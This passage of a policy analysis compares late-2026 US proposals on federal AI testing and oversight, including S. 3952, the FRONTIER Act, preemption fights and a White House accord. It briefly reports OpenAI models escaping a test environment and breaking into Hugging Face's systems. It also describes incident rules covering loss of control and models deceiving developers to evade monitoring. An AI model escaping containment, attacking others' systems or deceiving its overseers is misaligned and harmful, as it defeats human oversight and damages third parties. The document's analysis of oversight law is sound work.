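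Obernolte offered and withdrew another amendment that would have let the center hire as many technical experts as it needed. The bill allows 15, with pay up to the vice president's salary. Unlike the 30 places in S. 3952, which NIST could give to experts in any field, these would all be for the center. But the cap applies to personnel appointed "under this subsection", and the same subsection covers the center's ordinary staff. Read literally, the cap would limit the whole center to 15 people. The sponsors can't have meant this. Changing "subsection" to "paragraph" would fix it, since the cap is already in the paragraph on experts.

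The bill also contains smaller mistakes. It gives duties to an "Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation", but the official who runs NIST is the under secretary for standards and *technology*. Its table-of-contents entry still calls the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The three additions the committee accepted, all from Democrats, were more substantial. Bill Foster's addition covers standards for AI agents, and Foushee's adds research on explaining how AI systems reach their answers. George Whitesides's would have the center assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. S. 3952 does not mention such systems, which could improve faster than people can check them.

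### Parts of the Senate bill in other House bills

The committee approved ten bills that day, and several cover subjects that are also in S. 3952. H.R. 9341 would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for preparing federal data to train AI models. H.R. 8893 would support research on detecting and tracing AI-generated content, which is function E of the center in S. 3952. H.R. 6461 would start a pilot program on documenting AI models, which would come closer than S. 3952 does to the transparency standards its sponsors advertise.

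H.R. 9333 would add something that S. 3952 lacks, a voluntary national program for reporting and tracking flaws in AI systems.

Dividing the subjects this way helps because opposition to one bill need not block the others, but each bill needs its own time on the floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, by 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor.

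In April, Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had already introduced a single large bill, H.R. 8516, "to make certain improvements relating to artificial intelligence" (Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 8516* (2026)). Its first section is on the center. The House referred the bill to several committees, which usually slows passage.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte's most ambitious proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Members of Congress release discussion drafts to get comments, and a draft has no legislative status until a member introduces it.

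DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft uses text from S. 3952 to write the center into law, and adds a director whom the secretary of commerce would appoint. According to FedScoop, the draft would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 and have the center write voluntary standards, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress in AI.

The center would also gain authority over companies for the first time. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, describes the center's role as "quasi-regulatory" and notes that the draft would move the center out of NIST. The center would license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, and developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire one.

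Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the auditor would check twice a year whether the developer was following the law and adequately managing its models' risks, then send the results to the center. These developers would also have to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, meaning those of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

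In return, the draft would have given developers relief from state laws by preempting, or overriding, those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. According to an explanatory document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. It would also override a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data.

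The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the developers' duties largely mirror those in the state laws. The federal government would mainly have added the licensed auditors and one set of rules for the whole country.

Preemption drew most of the opposition to the draft. Two groups that support S. 3952 opposed the preemption provision the day the draft was released. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts.

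The draft drew opposition from people who wanted more rules, people who wanted fewer, and people who wanted states to decide. The House Democratic Commission on AI, which Lieu helps lead, opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Other Republicans objected to the regulation itself, Cybersecurity Dive reported, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

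### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a smaller bill based on the draft's provisions for advanced models. Days earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Indiana Republican Erin Houchin cites a breakout that week as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

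The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Each tier has the duties of the tiers below it as well as its own:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
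| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Have a licensed organization assess its handling of catastrophic risk at least every six months |

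"Critical safety incidents" include loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The June draft did not cover such deception, as the Future of Privacy Forum had pointed out. If a model escaped a test environment and attacked another company, its developer would probably have three days to tell the government, but no federal proposal on the center itself would require this.

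The secretary of commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer used it only internally. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. Anyone who defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation was willful. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on this ground by any other route.

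The bill does not mention the center. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the organizations and write the rules. The bill authorizes no money, though registration fees would pay for the register.

This looks like a serious gap, because the licensed organizations would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either. They would badly need tests like those the center develops. The secretary could presumably place the center under the new official, and H.R. 9363 would let the secretary study moving it elsewhere in the department. But if Congress passed both bills as written, H.R. 9363's ban on regulatory use could hinder emergency orders. If a developer voluntarily gave the center a dangerous model, the developer's lawyers could argue that the secretary must not base an emergency order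 on what the center had learned from it.

The preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. California's rule on summaries of training data would probably survive, because it concerns other matters. The effect on state laws on advanced models is less clear. Under the clause, no state may "adopt or enforce" such obligations, but a judge would have to decide whether a law already in force imposes "new" ones.

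LegiScan, which tracks legislation, lists the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, hoped the committee would take up the bill in September and wanted to add language on containing AI systems.

### Mandatory testing before release

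The FRONTIER Act would regulate how developers manage risk, but it would not require a government test of each model. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed such a requirement in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would give the secretary of energy 90 days to set up a testing program. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to take part before releasing systems above a set amount of computing power. Fines would start at $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Department of Energy would also write a plan for permanent federal oversight.

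Giving the job to the Department of Energy makes some sense, because its laboratories have the computers and the clearance for classified work. But the department would have to develop the knowledge of general-purpose models that the center has been gathering since 2023, or borrow the center's staff. Ninety days is very little time for either. S. 3952 gives NIST and the department a year to start even a voluntary program.

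At least one developer also wants compulsory tests. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, combined with a test of the developer's size. Companies would be exempt unless they earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. This exemption weakens the likely objection that a large company can afford rules that would burden its rivals.

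After the Hugging Face incident, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). The department would only have to consult the secretary of commerce. To pass both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, Congress would have to reconcile them, because the FRONTIER Act would let only the secretary of commerce restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

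### Cantwell's framework, and a draft from Cruz

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat behind S. 3952, proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks from advanced AI in October 2026. Her earlier statements indicate its direction. In March she said she was committed to developing a federal standard for AI (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026)). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she argued that the federal government must lead the testing of advanced models, using the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security.

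That is much stricter than S. 3952, which lets the government test only what developers offer. It suggests that Cantwell sees the voluntary bill as one part of a larger plan.

The framework soon faced the same argument over state laws. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it preempts state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. This is a fair point about rules that conflict, but the existing state laws on advanced models resemble one another, and a developer could often comply with all of them by following the strictest. A federal standard could also set a minimum that states may exceed, which would leave some of the patchwork but avoid the ceiling Carson fears.

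The Senate proposal with the most powerful backing comes from Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Semafor relayed the view that only their draft had a chance of passing before 2027, and reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text. Progressives wanted something stricter, and Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill.

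In 2024 Cruz dismissed the existential dangers of AI as theoretical, but he now says he is working on legislation about catastrophic biological and nuclear threats. He also chairs the committee that has S. 3952. If his bill needs an office that can test models for those threats, he might find the center more useful than he did two years ago. But his bill could equally well give that work to the Department of Energy.

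### The White House accord

The administration has separately pursued agreements with companies. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with developers on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticized its strategy as "ad-hoc". On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord of voluntary commitments with AI companies, the same day he signed the order on the term "Super Intelligence".

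Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is a little awkward. An auditor hired in December could still apply standards that arrive in January, but the company would have to choose one without knowing exactly what the auditor must be able to check. The accord also lacks the legal penalties of the FRONTIER Act, under which an organization could lose its license for approving a developer's inadequate safeguards. A company that broke its promise would face bad publicity and White House disapproval. That disapproval might matter a great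 deal to a company that wants federal contracts, but it would depend on how the president chose to respond.

Still, the accord includes Meta, which was not part of the center's announced testing agreements. It also calls for action within weeks, while most of the bills would take at least a year to have much effect.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who would test or audit | Voluntary or binding | Money or penalties | State laws |
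|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | The center and the national laboratories | Voluntary | No amount for the center | No preemption |
| H.R. 9363 | The center | Voluntary | $20 million a year | No preemption, but states could not regulate using what developers gave the center |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | The center, and auditors it licenses | Voluntary standards, binding audits | $100 million a year, fines up to $1 million a day | Preempts laws on developing models for three years |
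| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors, some of them under federal license | Binding | No funding, fines up to $1 million a day (more for defying an emergency order) | Preempts certain duties on catastrophic risk, with no end date |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Department of Energy | Binding, before release | Fines of at least $1 million a day | No preemption |
| Cantwell's stated position | Federal agencies and national laboratories in the lead | Would need a law | – | Favors a federal standard |
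| White House accord | Auditors the companies hire | Voluntary | No legal penalties | No effect |

Only the first three proposals would write the center into law. The two that rely only on voluntary testing have attracted little open opposition this year, but the one that would give the center authority over companies divided both parties within a day.

### Is a voluntary center a foundation for binding rules or a substitute for them?

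Supporters of binding rules disagree about whether to welcome a voluntary center. Supporters who welcome it argue that a legal duty to pass a test is worth little until someone can run the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would require the center to evaluate models before release but would not let it block their release. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as effective as the center's staff and tools allow.

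The center has taken about a month to publish its assessments of recent Chinese models. If the law gave it two weeks, developers could lawfully release many models before it had finished assessing them. A voluntary center with steady funding could spend several years improving its methods, which a later law could then require.

Definitions also take time. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and the institute notes that four years later it was still not settled which incidents companies must report. An office that has studied many AI failures should be able to define "loss of control" better than a committee working from a few news stories. On this view, passing S. 3952 now would make a later binding law more likely to work.

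The opposing argument is that a popular, harmless AI law could reduce the political pressure for a stricter one. Congress passes few laws on AI, and members who have voted for one can tell voters that they have acted. Developers can then respond to any stricter bill by saying that the government should first see how the voluntary system performs. That system could perform badly for years without anyone outside noticing, because the companies with the most to hide can decline to take part and the center does not have to publish its findings. The hacking incidents of 2026 support this argument, because the center's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not prevent them.

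Congress could also make a bad bargain by combining a voluntary center with broad preemption. States would lose their power to regulate developers without the federal government gaining any. S. 3952 does not include broad preemption, but a negotiator could add it at the last minute in December.

NIST's history can support either side. Its Cybersecurity Framework became a requirement for federal agencies, but most private companies can still ignore it. Obernolte and Trahan's work can also support either side. In June they added binding audits to text from the Senate bill, as people who want a foundation for regulation would hope. In July they wrote the binding rules without the center, which suggests that regulation doesn't have to wait for it.

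S. 3952 seems more likely than H.R. 9363 to lay a foundation for regulation, because nothing in it would stop Congress or the states from regulating later, and the country needs competent testers under almost any system of rules. Cruz opposed the 2024 bill partly because he expected regulation to follow. The fear that testing would become a substitute for regulation applies better to H.R. 9363, which would create the more capable testing office but bar regulators from using what developers told it. Deleting that restriction would remove most of the problem, though some developers might then share less.

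If Congress passes a bill that keeps testing voluntary, it could reduce the risk of complacency by requiring the center to report which large developers had refused testing. The number of refusals would help show whether the voluntary system was working, and a high number would be a good reason to make the tests compulsory.

### What could still pass

As of early December 2026, S. 3952 has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since February. H.R. 9363 has cleared its committee but must still pass the full House and then the Senate. This Congress has about four weeks left, which is hardly enough time for either bill to go through every stage on its own. In September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described the chance of an AI safety law before the November election as perhaps remote.

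The annual defense bill is the best remaining route for writing the center into law. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers can add provisions that neither version contained, and the bill was still open to changes on AI in December. On December 3, the Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were considering adding stricter export controls on AI chips to the bill (*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*). It is unclear whether the bill contains any text on the center.

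Negotiators customarily seek the consent of the committees that normally handle a subject. Consent should be easy to get in the House, because the chairman of the Science Committee is a sponsor of H.R. 9363. In the Senate, negotiators would have to persuade Cruz, whose objections helped keep the center out of the defense bill in 2024. He has more reason to bargain now because he wants a bill of his own.

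Congress would also need to reconcile the two bills on the center. Negotiators would have to choose a name, decide who may see developers' material, and settle on $20 million a year, some other figure or none. A short compromise is quite possible, for instance one combining the House bill's list of duties with the Senate bill's lack of an end date. A bill that preempts state AI laws would be far harder to pass. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and the reaction to the June draft suggests that opposition to preemption has not weakened much.

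The other possibility is a spending bill, which could give the center more money for fiscal 2027 without any authorization, as Congress did for 2026. Large year-end spending packages also sometimes carry unrelated laws. It is unclear whether any spending bill includes language on the center.

Most likely, none of these bills will become law before 3 January 2027. S. 3952, H.R. 9363, the FRONTIER Act, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would then all lapse. The unanimous vote in the House Science Committee would have no formal effect in the new Congress, and sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills under new numbers and take them back through committee. They could reuse the text immediately, though the Senate sponsors took almost 14 months to do so after their first bill lapsed.

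The center would continue to exist, and its agreements with developers, Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord would remain in effect. The accord's standards for internal controls are due four weeks into the new Congress, so the companies' auditors may start work before any committee votes on a new bill.
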